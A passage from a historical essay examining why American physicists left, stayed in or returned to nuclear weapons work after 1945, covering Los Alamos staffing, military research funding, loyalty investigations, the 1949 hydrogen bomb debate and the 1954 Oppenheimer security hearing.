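These figures don't measure how many people objected to the work. The wartime staff included about 1,600 enlisted men with scientific or technical training, whom the Army was about to discharge. If they had all left, that alone would explain the fall from 3,000 to 1,400. Some took civilian jobs at the laboratory, so some civilians must have left too. But Truslow and Smith write that most of the soldiers simply wanted to get out of uniform and go home.

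Almost all the senior scientists left. All eight of the laboratory's wartime division leaders had gone by 8 February 1946, when Robert Wilson left. Many of the academics were on leave from universities that wanted them back, and others had offers of better pay. Living conditions were also poor. Bartman mentions the physicist Hans Bethe among those who left in the winter when the water pipes froze, but according to the official list he left on 2 January, before the pipes froze in February.

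Wilson's later refusal to do any more secret weapons work is better evidence of an objection than his departure. Groves would not keep Szilard in the project after the war, and Szilard turned to biology. The weapons programme lost both critics through selection, Wilson by his own choice and Szilard by Groves's.

Bradbury encouraged people to decide whether to stay by ending, in September 1946, the government's promise to pay the moving expenses of anyone who left. He called this shaking the tree. He later said that people stayed partly because they "shared my opinions of what the Laboratory was supposed to do", so the staff was also selected for its views.

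Truslow and Smith give several reasons why people stayed, so they go too far when they write that those who stayed had committed themselves, by staying, to the laboratory's success. The laboratory raised salaries in February 1946, and people liked the work and the mountains. Some believed the country needed the weapons, and some were loyal to the place where their careers had begun. The younger physicists with doctorates had done almost all their scientific work in government laboratories since 1940, and many had become used to the speed and the technical support without realising it. Such loyalty and habit could well have absorbed people, but Truslow and Smith don't record what any of these physicists had thought about weapons beforehand, so we can't tell whether their views had changed.

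### Bradbury's reason for continuing

Bradbury explained his reasons to the laboratory's senior staff on 1 October 1945. He suspected that nobody would ever use the weapons again, and he disliked what stockpiling them implied. But the government was about to seek international cooperation, and he thought it would be suicidal to weaken its bargaining power over the next few months. He said the country must never be in the position of "saying it has something which it has not got". He would continue weapons research until it was clear that the laboratory could stop. He also told the staff that he would not appeal to their patriotism, because he considered that a wartime argument.

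Someone outside Los Alamos could have found this persuasive. It was also a new form of conditional participation, because it tied weapons work to the outcome of a negotiation. Bradbury had another argument that did not depend on diplomacy. *Los Alamos After the War*, a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, quotes him telling the staff that another bomb test would give them intellectual stimulus and "might even be FUN".

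By November 1946 the few months had become indefinite, and Bradbury was writing to the new Atomic Energy Commission on the assumption that the country would need weapons research "for an unknown time to come". Absorption is only one possible explanation for this change. Bartman notes that the Soviet Union was extending its power in Eastern Europe during the first year of peace, and an outsider could have drawn the same conclusion from the newspapers. Bradbury had also never been reluctant to build the bomb. He said of the first test that he had no deep emotional thoughts and was "just damned pleased that it went off".

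Other senior staff wanted to keep the laboratory but change its work. In August 1946 six of them, including the physicists John Manley and Philip Morrison, wrote a policy paper, reprinted in Meade's *The Postwar Laboratory* (2016). They proposed that Los Alamos do fundamental research and leave the manufacture, stockpiling and routine testing of bombs to the armed forces or industry. They argued on practical grounds that good researchers would not put up with factory work in peacetime and that research suffered when it competed with production. They denied that they were glossing over the laboratory's responsibility for weapons. Still, under their proposal, a physicist could stay at Los Alamos and do daily work much like that at a university.

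### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

While the laboratory was losing its staff, Congress was deciding who would run it. In October 1945 the government's supporters introduced the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped draft. It would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control of all forms of atomic energy (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). Gosling reports that anyone who broke its security rules could have faced ten years in prison and a fine of $100,000.

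Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer, three of the four members of the Scientific Panel, supported the bill, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. He told Congress that such total control should not be the pattern for the future, and that scientific gossip was "the lifeblood of physics" (quoted in Time's *Terribly More Terrible*). There was a practical reason to accept an imperfect bill, since Bradbury had warned his staff that the longer Congress took, the fewer good people would remain. We don't know how much this influenced the three men, but they had spent the summer working with the officials who now wanted the bill, and they may have trusted those officials more than their junior colleagues did.

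Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge were furious. They had tolerated military control during the war, but now they wanted to exchange ideas freely again. They formed local associations, wrote articles, gave lectures and went to Washington to lobby. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The House committee, flooded with protests, began to overhaul the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a parliamentary manoeuvre to delay it in the Senate.

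Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute. Its first version reflected the views of the project's scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Groves objected to its weak security provisions, the small role it gave the military, and civilian custody of the weapons. The Senate passed an amended bill on 1 June 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

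Some of the same scientists had failed completely a year earlier, when Szilard's petition ended up in a secret file. This time they could speak in public, and Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of a history by Jessica Wang, attributes the campaign's success to its open appeals to voters and politicians. The campaigners were also asking for less in 1946, when they wanted a different body to control the government's main new weapon, than in the summer of 1945, when they had wanted to change how the government used it in war.

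The Act put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) under civilian leaders who answered to the President and Congress, and it ended Army control of the laboratories. Secrecy remained, and courts could impose the death penalty on anyone who passed on secret atomic data in order to injure the United States. This was far harsher than the ten-year prison term the scientists had protested.

Weapons work continued under the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946). Its opening findings called the bomb's military significance "evident" but said the effects of civilian uses could not yet be determined. The University of California went on running Los Alamos, and by 1947 atomic bombs had become a key part of American defence, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World*. Scientists could therefore campaign for the Act without opposing the bomb, or design bombs while working for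 the civilian commission.

### Military money

Most physicists who left Los Alamos for a university still depended on the military, because it paid for most of their research. The standard figures come from the historian Paul Forman, whose colleague David Kaiser (2020) presented them in a lecture at MIT. Between the eve of the Second World War and the early 1950s, American spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold, or about 24 per cent a year. Defence agencies supplied 96 per cent of the money for basic physics at universities in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, four years after Congress set up the civilian National Science Foundation.

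These percentages count the AEC as a defence agency, which is reasonable because it ran the weapons complex, but it also paid for particle accelerators with no direct military use. Even so, a physicist in 1954 who refused money from any agency connected with weapons could have competed for only 2 per cent of the total.

Military money also created new institutions. Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) quotes the historian Stuart Leslie on the classified research the armed forces paid for at universities and the laboratories they set up under university management, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defence. The money also influenced what physicists studied. Physics Today's *Cold War science* cites the historian Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers.

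One objection is that this money shaped what physicists studied but not what they believed, since they could accept it without coming to approve of the Navy's weapons. Half of the research money from the Office of Naval Research went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities. Robert Hofstadter won a Nobel Prize for studying how electrons scatter, using an accelerator that the office paid for.

Stanford's plan for a two-mile accelerator is an even better example. The historian Zuoyue Wang, in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, shows that the physicists who proposed the $78 million project in April 1957 gave almost no reason for public funding except its value to physics. They assumed the government would pay. The AEC justified its spending on accelerators to Congress by pointing to competition with the Soviet Union. The physicists could ask for the money without sharing this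 aim or even mentioning it.

Historians disagree about what such arrangements did to physicists. Forman argues that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy" and that society used them far more than they used it. Daniel Kevles replies that most physicists welcomed defence work as a broadening of their field and were happy to contribute to national security, especially after the Korean War began in 1950. Both could be right, since physicists may have welcomed the work without noticing how much it limited them.

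The objection is mostly correct about individual belief. Forman's percentages measure dependence, so we cannot infer from them that anyone changed his mind. If Kevles is right, many physicists had either always supported defence work or were persuaded to by the Korean War. People without research grants also reacted to that war.

But military money could still change the profession's average opinion. It determined which laboratories grew and which students found places, and therefore who the next decade's physicists would be. It also gave professors who disliked weapons a reason to be discreet, since they could lose their grants by objecting openly. A professor who complied in this way could keep his opinion, but his students would seldom hear him object.

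### Clearances and loyalty investigations

Security checks affected opinion more directly. Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) covers the years before the AEC revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954. Many politicians believed there were atomic secrets the Soviet Union might steal, though serious scientists told them this was far too simple. The government investigated scientists' politics and friendships, held hearings at which the accused had few legal protections, and refused travel documents to foreign scientists who wanted to enter the country and Americans who wanted to leave it.

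The investigators examined people's opinions as well as their contacts with Communists. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, complained in his diary that reports listed a belief in "the international control of atomic energy" as derogatory information. Oppenheimer, Bohr and Franck had all held that belief, and it had been official American policy in 1946. Counting it against people would tend to remove the scientists who had wanted to prevent an arms race.

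Some scientists chose to avoid government work. In 1948 a congressional committee attacked Edward Condon, who had left Los Alamos in 1943 over its secrecy rules and by then directed the National Bureau of Standards. Time reported that the attack had helped scare other scientists away from government jobs. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago, whose members had all worked on the bomb project, commissioned a poll of scientists' views on government service.

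The investigations also changed how the remaining critics behaved. According to Physics World's summary of Wang's argument, scientists' organisations retreated from public campaigning and tried to negotiate privately for limited goals. This won some relief at first but made them lose most of their influence over science and security policy. Most individuals who came under suspicion defended themselves by declaring their loyalty, and so tacitly accepted that the government was entitled to question it.

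So scientists' silence in the early 1950s is not good evidence that they had come to agree with weapons policy. Some critics had lost their jobs or never applied, and others had decided speaking out was too dangerous. But the review adds that most American scientists were willing to serve the defence establishment, by taking its research money or by working on weapons. Fear of investigation can explain at most part of what these scientists did.

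### Part-time consultants

Many scientists who left Los Alamos continued to help it. According to Truslow and Smith, some of the senior people who left had strong convictions against any further secret weapons work, but a larger number thought that someone had to do it and were more or less willing to help. The laboratory hired many of them as consultants and brought them back for visits. In August 1946, 57 outsiders, including staff from the project's other laboratories, attended a six-day conference on Los Alamos's technical programme.

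The consulting arrangement suited both sides. National Academies Press' *Norris E. Bradbury* credits it with recovering much of the knowledge that the wartime staff had taken with them. The consultants had secure jobs elsewhere and could work on interesting problems without living in the laboratory's poor housing.

The numbers of people who left or stayed are a poor measure of support for the bomb because some who left kept working as consultants. A professor who went home in January 1946 and returned every summer counts among those who left, though his advice could be worth more than a year of a junior physicist's work. His case also doesn't fit a simple story of absorption, since he had moved away and his livelihood no longer depended on the laboratory. He most likely returned because he thought the work was necessary. But he also kept his ties to old friends and hard problems, which can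 absorb people too, and few consultants left records detailed enough to show whether conviction or those ties mattered more.

### Recruits who never faced the choice of 1945

The passage of time changed who worked on weapons more than any of this did. Bradbury's recruiters visited universities across the country. Kaiser calculates that after the war the number of new doctorates in physics grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. Two physicists, Phelps and Pollard (1956), wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* that a high proportion of their profession's working hours had been tied to national security for fifteen years.

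A physicist who finished a doctorate in 1955 at age 27 had been 17 when Germany surrendered. He had never joined a project to stop Hitler, so Germany's defeat could not take away his reason for working on weapons. The laboratory that offered him a job was permanent, and the Soviet Union had bombs too. Employers may not have encouraged him to think about any of this. Kaiser found that advertisements for physics jobs in the profession's main magazine mostly promised a comfortable suburban family life and said less about the research.

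As such recruits replaced the wartime staff, a laboratory could end up with no one who remembered the doubts of 1945, even if none of the doubters had changed their minds. This large-scale selection does not explain how the recruits themselves came to feel as they did about making weapons.

### Gusterson's fieldwork at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson tried to answer that question at Livermore, the California weapons laboratory that opened in 1952. He had been an anti-nuclear activist and became curious when he found he liked a Livermore scientist he was debating. He began his research in 1984 and spent two and a half years studying the laboratory, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). He interviewed staff, observed life in the town and its churches, and published the results in 1996 as *Nuclear Rites*.

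The weapons scientists did not match all of Gusterson's expectations. MIT News reports that they did not fear their own weapons, that three-quarters were active Christians, and that a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and President Reagan's policies. They justified their work by deterrence, saying they designed weapons so that nobody would use them.

Gusterson found that many weapons scientists were deeply convinced their work was moral, although critics had claimed they didn't think about ethics. He quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement. King thought most employees had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and had given little thought to whether it was moral. Both accounts could be true of someone who took the job for the salary and later came to believe it was moral.

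Gusterson thought the laboratory helped to produce that view. Job interviews gave applicants their first idea of what the laboratory expected. New employees then waited while the government investigated them for a security clearance. *Nuclear Rites* (Yee, 1998), a review of Gusterson's book, notes that he treats this investigation as a rite of passage, like the ceremonies by which other societies turn outsiders into members. Once cleared, employees shared secrets with colleagues that they could not tell their families. Taking part in nuclear tests and sharing the group's jokes bound them more closely to it. One joke was a picture of a missile on its way to the Soviet Union, above a greeting-card slogan about caring enough to send the very best.

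In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign organisation, Gusterson writes that the laboratory shapes its scientists' beliefs and vocabulary and also "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". This is close to what Kelman called identification, adopting a view to maintain a relationship. It does not quite fit the definition of absorption used here, because most of these scientists were learning a reason for the work after taking the job, rather than having joined for a reason that later lapsed.

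Gusterson's findings may not apply to Los Alamos in 1946. He studied one laboratory forty years after Hiroshima, and Gusterson (2005) divides the history of the weapons laboratories into three periods with different ways of training scientists. Secrecy also restricted what people could tell him. He relied heavily on their memories of earlier feelings, and people who have spent years in a job may remember their doubts as smaller than they were, or their conversion as more thoughtful.

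Selection is the larger difficulty in judging how much the laboratory changed its scientists. Livermore employed liberals as well as hawks, and many of its staff kept their political opinions on other subjects. But liberals who objected to nuclear weapons would seldom have applied, and those who became unhappy could leave, as King did. To measure the laboratory's effect, someone would have had to interview scientists before they started and again years later, along with people who had turned down the same job.

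## The hydrogen bomb: opponents, advocates and those who came back

Nobody did such before-and-after interviews for the hydrogen bomb, but several physicists wrote down their objections to it in 1949 and 1950 and then worked on it. The argument began on 23 September 1949, when Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee (GAC), a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build the Super, as physicists called early hydrogen bomb designs.

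### The advice of October 1949

Eight of the nine members, including Fermi, Rabi and Conant, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect of the Super but could not conclude that the country should hold back. The members heard from the diplomat George Kennan, General Omar Bradley and Bethe, among others.

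The General Advisory Committee (1949) supported further work on atomic bombs, but none of its members would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super. They wanted the AEC to study building more plants, work harder on atomic bombs for the battlefield, and develop the "booster", a fission bomb strengthened by a little fusion fuel.

Some of their reasons were technical. A fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a still heavier form that reactors would have to make. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. Even so, the members thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of success within five years.

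The committee expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. 100 atomic bombs on separate targets could therefore destroy as much ground as the largest Super. The committee could not tell whether those bombs or the Super would be cheaper, and it saw no economic case for smaller superbombs. The Super was therefore worth having only for very large targets, which in practice meant cities. The members wrote that its use would carry the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had.

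Conant drafted the majority annex, which six members signed. They argued that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. The bomb's power had no natural limit, they said, because more deuterium could always be added, and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also feared the radioactivity from even a few explosions. They doubted that an American programme would deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, and thought that if the Soviets attacked with a Super, atomic bombs would be about as effective for retaliation as an American Super. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote, although in the next sentence they allowed for a change in the climate of world opinion.

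Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and said that nobody who granted dignity to human beings, enemies included, could justify using it. They wanted Truman to announce that starting to develop it would be wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build one. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States could probably detect a test. The full committee noted that some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response, and the AEC's commissioners took these members to be Fermi and Rabi. So although Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon most strongly, they were more willing than the majority to see it built if diplomacy failed.

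In June 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi had belonged to the panel that claimed no special competence in political and military questions. Now they gave advice on both, and on morality. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) explained to other physicists that the committee's legal role was to advise on scientific and technical matters.

The commissioners split three to two. They sent Truman their views in a memorandum of November 1949, Lilienthal's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949).

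| Adviser | Advice to Truman | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Six GAC members | Renounce the Super without conditions | Perhaps a change in world opinion |
| Fermi and Rabi | Call it wrong in principle and invite a joint pledge | Soviet refusal of the pledge |
| Commissioners Lilienthal and Pike | Decide against it for now and say so publicly | They named nothing in particular |
| Commissioner Smyth | Decide against it and offer new talks on international control | Failure of the talks, which might require an early review |
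| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | Approach Moscow secretly about international control | If the approach failed, build it with the Defense Department's agreement |

### The case for building it

Lewis Strauss, a financier, had started the discussion inside the AEC with a memorandum urging work on the Super. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November (Strauss, 1949), he argued that the bomb was probably feasible and that the Soviets had the skill to make it. They had known the principle for years, he wrote, and might already be well along. He believed "a government of atheists" would not refrain on moral grounds. He warned that if the United States gave up the weapon, the Soviet Union might become the only country to own one, and said American policy had always been to be at least as well armed as any other nation.

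He did not think renunciation would work as a gesture either. The Kremlin would not believe it, and if the United States reversed it during a crisis, that would look like a statement of hostile intent. He also had answers to two of the committee's other objections. An army could use the bomb against a mobilised enemy force as well as a city. New studies suggested that it would take many hundreds of these bombs to pollute the atmosphere dangerously, whereas the commissioners had earlier feared that ten might be enough.

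Strauss also quoted the Scientific Panel's June 1945 recommendation, which called fusion reactions one of the most important subjects to study. This was a fair challenge to Oppenheimer and Fermi, who had both served on the panel, though they could have wanted to understand fusion without wanting a hydrogen bomb.

By now Strauss was asking for the "highest priority" and no longer proposed to approach Moscow first. He also assumed that the United States had to match any Soviet weapon, although the committee had argued that atomic bombs could deter a Soviet Super. Gordon Dean came closer to answering that argument when he wrote that Soviet leaders might be deterred if they knew one weapon could obliterate Moscow. An advocate could add that fewer bombers would have to get through.

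Lawrence's circle at Berkeley feared that the Soviets were already ahead. His colleague Luis Alvarez wrote in his diary in October 1949 that the only thing to do seemed to be to get there first and hope that the bomb would prove impossible. Teller had worked on the idea for years and believed it would succeed if enough good people joined him. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1950, he urged physicists to return to the laboratories and argued that it was not their job to decide whether to build the bomb. Yet he himself, along with Strauss and Lawrence, had "lobbied furiously behind the scenes" against the committee's report, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a web history of the later security hearing.

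Events of the previous two years had made the advocates' fears easier to share. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published a quarter of a century later, lists a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the Communist victory in China. The advocates were also right that the Soviets were interested in a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who joined Soviet work on fusion weapons in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This counts against the hope that American restraint would set an example, but it matters less for the majority's claim about retaliation, which did not depend on Soviet restraint.

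### Truman's decision

On 31 January 1950, Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, on the advice of a committee of Lilienthal and the Secretaries of State and Defense. According to Gordon Arneson, who had been the Interim Committee's secretary in 1945, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When the three men said yes, he replied that there was no choice.

In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His letter to Lilienthal the same day, in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, sounded more cautious. He asked the AEC to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible, and forbade the release of any further official information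 about it without his approval.

The advisory committee had already explained that this caution meant little, because nobody could find out whether the Super worked without building and exploding it. The officials whose advice Truman followed saw the problem too. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the policy review that he ordered with the decision, includes a passage on whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge the more fundamental decisions still to come. On 7 July, two weeks after the Korean War began, Truman asked Congress for $260 million for new plants to carry out his January order (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President Regarding a Request for Supplemental Appropriations*).

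He never proposed the joint pledge that Fermi and Rabi had wanted. Nobody therefore knows how the Soviet Union would have replied.

### The idea that made it work

In the leading hydrogen bomb design in 1950, a fission bomb was supposed to heat one end of a container of liquid deuterium and start a fusion reaction that would spread through the rest like a flame. But calculations at Los Alamos showed that the hot deuterium would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. Adding more tritium would help, but reactors making tritium could not use the same neutrons to make plutonium.

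Early in 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a fission bomb to squeeze a separate container of fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller realised that X-rays from the fission bomb could compress the fuel, because they would reach it before the blast did. Compression packs the nuclei closer together, so they collide and fuse more often. At ten times the density, each nucleus is roughly ten times as likely to react in a given moment, and the fuel can release most of its energy before it flies apart or cools.

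In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe called this design a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned, and credited Teller alone. Most historians also credit Ulam. Los Alamos first tested the design on 1 November 1952, exploding a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Oppenheimer explained his reaction at his security hearing in April 1954: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (Polenberg's edition of the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). He added that people argue about what to do with it only after it has worked, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing", but the new design fitted together so well that no technical reason for hesitation remained, only the military, political and human questions.

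But the committee had not relied mainly on technical doubts. Its members already thought in 1949 that the bomb would probably work, and six of them said it should never be produced. The 1951 discovery made success nearly certain. That could change how many people to assign to the work, but it did not address the charge that the weapon might be used for genocide.

### Teller, who did not need converting

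Teller chose weapons work before Los Alamos existed. He recalled hesitating until May 1940, when he heard Roosevelt tell a meeting of scientists that they had a duty to help defend free countries. He took up the hydrogen bomb in 1942. At Los Alamos he worked on it when his superiors wanted help with the fission bomb, and he left in 1946 because Bradbury would not make the hydrogen bomb the laboratory's main task.

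Selection fits Teller's case best, since the hydrogen bomb programme gave influence to a man who had wanted the weapon from the start. His 1945 reply to Szilard, that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to warn people about war, is also consistent with selection. Los Alamos did not absorb him. He worked for years to change its aims, and when he could not get his way he helped to create another laboratory.

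He publicly welcomed the American plan for international control in 1946, so he was not simply a hawk in those years. The Soviet rejection of the plan may have persuaded him that only strength would work. The verdict would change if a letter turned up from the early 1940s in which he called fusion weapons wrong, or said he would work on them only against Germany.

### Bethe, who hoped to prove it impossible

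Bethe had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war and then returned to Cornell University. Teller tried to recruit him in October 1949, and Bethe considered it before declining. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists called on the government to pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first, and in April he argued in *Scientific American* that the moral question mattered most. He did not think Americans could save their liberties and values by fighting with it.

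That summer Bethe began working on fusion weapons after all. He told the 1954 hearing that he had mainly hoped to prove them impossible, since nothing would make the United States safer than conclusive proof that nobody could build them. In other accounts he also cited the Korean War, which began in June 1950. The two reasons are compatible, because the war made the Soviet danger seem more urgent and a proof of impossibility would have removed the part of it he feared most.

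The 1951 design ended that hope. He testified that if hydrogen bombs were possible, "we should have that first and as soon as possible". This was understandable, because Soviet physicists could discover whatever Americans could. He then played a leading part in the theoretical work for the 1952 test.

Persuasion fits Bethe best. He was a university professor who did not need the job, and he could have explained his reasons to anyone outside Los Alamos who was allowed to hear them. But his article had opposed the hydrogen bomb on the assumption that it would work, so discovering that it did work did not answer his objection. He had also kept visiting Los Alamos as a consultant, and friendship or interest in the problem may have made it easier for him to set the moral objection aside. If his letters from the summer of 1950 were mostly about missing his colleagues and the work, and hardly mentioned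 Korea or the Soviets, that would be evidence of absorption.

### Oppenheimer, who was less opposed than he seemed

Oppenheimer took at least two positions on the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. On 21 October he wrote to Conant that he was not sure the "miserable thing" would work, but it would be folly to oppose exploring it. Nine days later he signed Conant's annex, which said it should never be produced. According to a transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said at the hearing that he and his colleagues had told the AEC their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", but he conceded that the annex had opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

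After Truman's decision, Oppenheimer stayed on as chairman and stopped arguing in public. Bethe testified that Truman had ordered the committee not to discuss its reasons, and that Oppenheimer obeyed so strictly that he would no longer talk about policy with Bethe at all. Oppenheimer complied with an order from an elected president and kept a post that let him advise on other things.

Oppenheimer may have supported the new design in 1951 because he reasoned as Bethe did about the Soviets, which would be persuasion, or because a good design appealed to him, which looks more like absorption through pride in clever work. His remark about the design's sweetness suggests the second, but he made it three years later, at a hearing where he needed to show that his early opposition was not disloyal. He was still trying to restrain the weapon in 1952, when he chaired a State Department panel that wanted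 to postpone the first test.

The best reading is therefore that he was complying in 1950, and that afterwards he was partly complying and partly persuaded, with persuasion probably counting for more. The most useful new evidence would be a note from June 1951, when he and other advisers met at Princeton to review the design. If the note gave his reasons and they were about Soviet progress, persuasion would explain nearly all of his later position.

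The committee he chaired was changing too. In October 1949 eight of its nine members had signed an annex against the weapon. By early 1952 four of the nine seats had new occupants, two of whom, Willard Libby and John von Neumann, had supported the Super. Oppenheimer, Conant and Lee DuBridge left that summer when their terms ended, leaving only two of the eight who had signed. This turnover greatly changed the committee's opinion, even if no individual member had changed his mind.

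### Fermi, who worked on what he had called evil

Fermi wrote more harshly about the hydrogen bomb than anyone else in this section, but he was back at Los Alamos within a year. In the summer of 1950 he and Ulam calculated whether a fusion reaction would spread through a cylinder of deuterium. Their discouraging results helped show that the old design would fail.

At the 1954 hearing he said he had thought it would be easier to outlaw a weapon that did not yet exist, and that if this failed, one should "with considerable regret go ahead". Lilienthal and the other commissioners had described his position in almost the same way in November 1949, so he was already willing to go ahead before his time at Los Alamos in 1950.

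Fermi had been willing to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb if an attempt at agreement failed, but Truman never made the attempt. Fermi could have said that his condition had not been met and stayed in Chicago. He seems instead to have treated Truman's decision as final and helped with the calculations more out of compliance than persuasion, as he might have helped with any government problem he was good at.

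Fermi died in November 1954 and left little record of his motives, so this verdict is less certain than the others. We would group him with Bethe if we had evidence that he wrote in 1950 that he hoped to show the bomb was impossible. Absorption would be a better explanation if he had told friends that he no longer thought the bomb evil, without saying why.

### York, Livermore and a late change of mind

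Herbert York was 27 when the advisory committee met, and he had never faced the choices the older men had. He had spent the war separating uranium for Lawrence, and he was a junior physicist at Berkeley when Lawrence's laboratory took on measurements for a fusion experiment in the Pacific.

In *The Advisors*, his 1976 book on the decision, he listed his reasons for joining: the Cold War, the technical challenge, and the chance to work with great physicists he admired, including Bethe and Fermi. He was not cleared to read the committee's report, so he knew the case against the Super only from Teller and Lawrence, who thought that case foolish. Bethe and Fermi had objected to the Super, but the documents showing this were secret, and their presence would have suggested to a young man in his position that serious people had no objection.

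Teller had left Los Alamos in 1951 after quarrelling with Bradbury about the pace of the work, and he campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. The advisory committee opposed it. Lawrence offered a site at Livermore, the Air Force supported the plan, and the laboratory opened in September 1952. Lawrence chose York, then 30, to run it. (The first Livermore designs, tested in 1953, failed to produce the expected explosions. Los Alamos had built the successful device of 1952.)

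York ran Livermore until 1958 and then took senior research posts at the Defense Department. In the 1960s he became a critic of the arms race and argued for a test ban. In 1975 he concluded that the advice of October 1949 had been basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited, relied on large fission bombs as insurance, and still caught up in time if the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb first.

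York does not strictly fit the definition of absorption, because none of his reasons for joining had lapsed. He got there by selection, since Lawrence picked a capable young man who had heard one side of the argument. As far as anyone can tell, persuasion changed his mind later. The change also partly fits what the psychologist Herbert Kelman would expect of a view that depends on membership, because York's earlier view weakened after he left the laboratory. But leaving brought him new information as well as new colleagues. His Washington posts let him compare what each armed service claimed it needed, and by 1975 he could quote the committee's report, which the government had declassified the year before. If he had criticised the arms race in a memorandum from his Livermore years, that would show he did not have to leave in order to change his mind. Evidence that he already doubted the whole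 enterprise in 1952 would instead suggest that he served as director out of compliance.

### The hearing of 1954

Strauss became chairman of the AEC in 1953. That December the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a letter of charges. Nichols was the officer who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. But Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb both before and after Truman's decision.

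A three-man board heard the case in private from 12 April to 6 May 1954. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, there were 40 witnesses, 32 of them on Oppenheimer's side. But his lawyers had to leave the room when the board discussed secrets, and the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, refused to tell them in advance whom he would call. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone, and Strauss told the Bureau that this had been "most helpful" because the AEC knew beforehand what moves he was considering, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*.

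In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal. But he had found many of Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated, and said he would "feel personally more secure if public matters would rest in other hands". When the chairman asked about clearance, Teller answered that, judging by Oppenheimer's decisions since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant it. *Time* reported that Teller also claimed the hydrogen bomb would have come sooner if men like Oppenheimer had given the work their moral support after the war. Bethe disagreed, arguing that there was no sound design to work on before 1951 and that more people could not have made progress without one.

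Teller lost many friends over the testimony. A Princeton physicist recalled on Web of Stories that Bethe had tried to talk Teller out of testifying and called it the most unpleasant conversation of his life. Their friendship ended with that conversation. In a Web of Stories recording, Teller later said he regretted his answer about clearance but did not think he could have said less under oath.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but still voted two to one against him. The AEC confirmed the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Henry Smyth, who had also voted against the Super in 1949, cast the dissenting vote.

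Other scientists saw a warning to themselves. The Federation of American Scientists collected protests from that June, including a letter that 214 scientists at the Argonne laboratory sent to the AEC. Many of the protesters objected to the charge that Oppenheimer had lacked "enthusiasm" for the hydrogen bomb. The council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who feared such treatment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Vannevar Bush had told the board much the same, calling Oppenheimer a man "pilloried because he had strong opinions".

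The council's argument was about incentives, and it holds even if nobody was dishonest, because an adviser can keep his opinion and leave it out of the memorandum. The hearing made it much easier for advisers to imagine how giving unwelcome advice could hurt them. Nobody has shown how much advice it suppressed, since such omissions are hard to find afterwards.

### His security record

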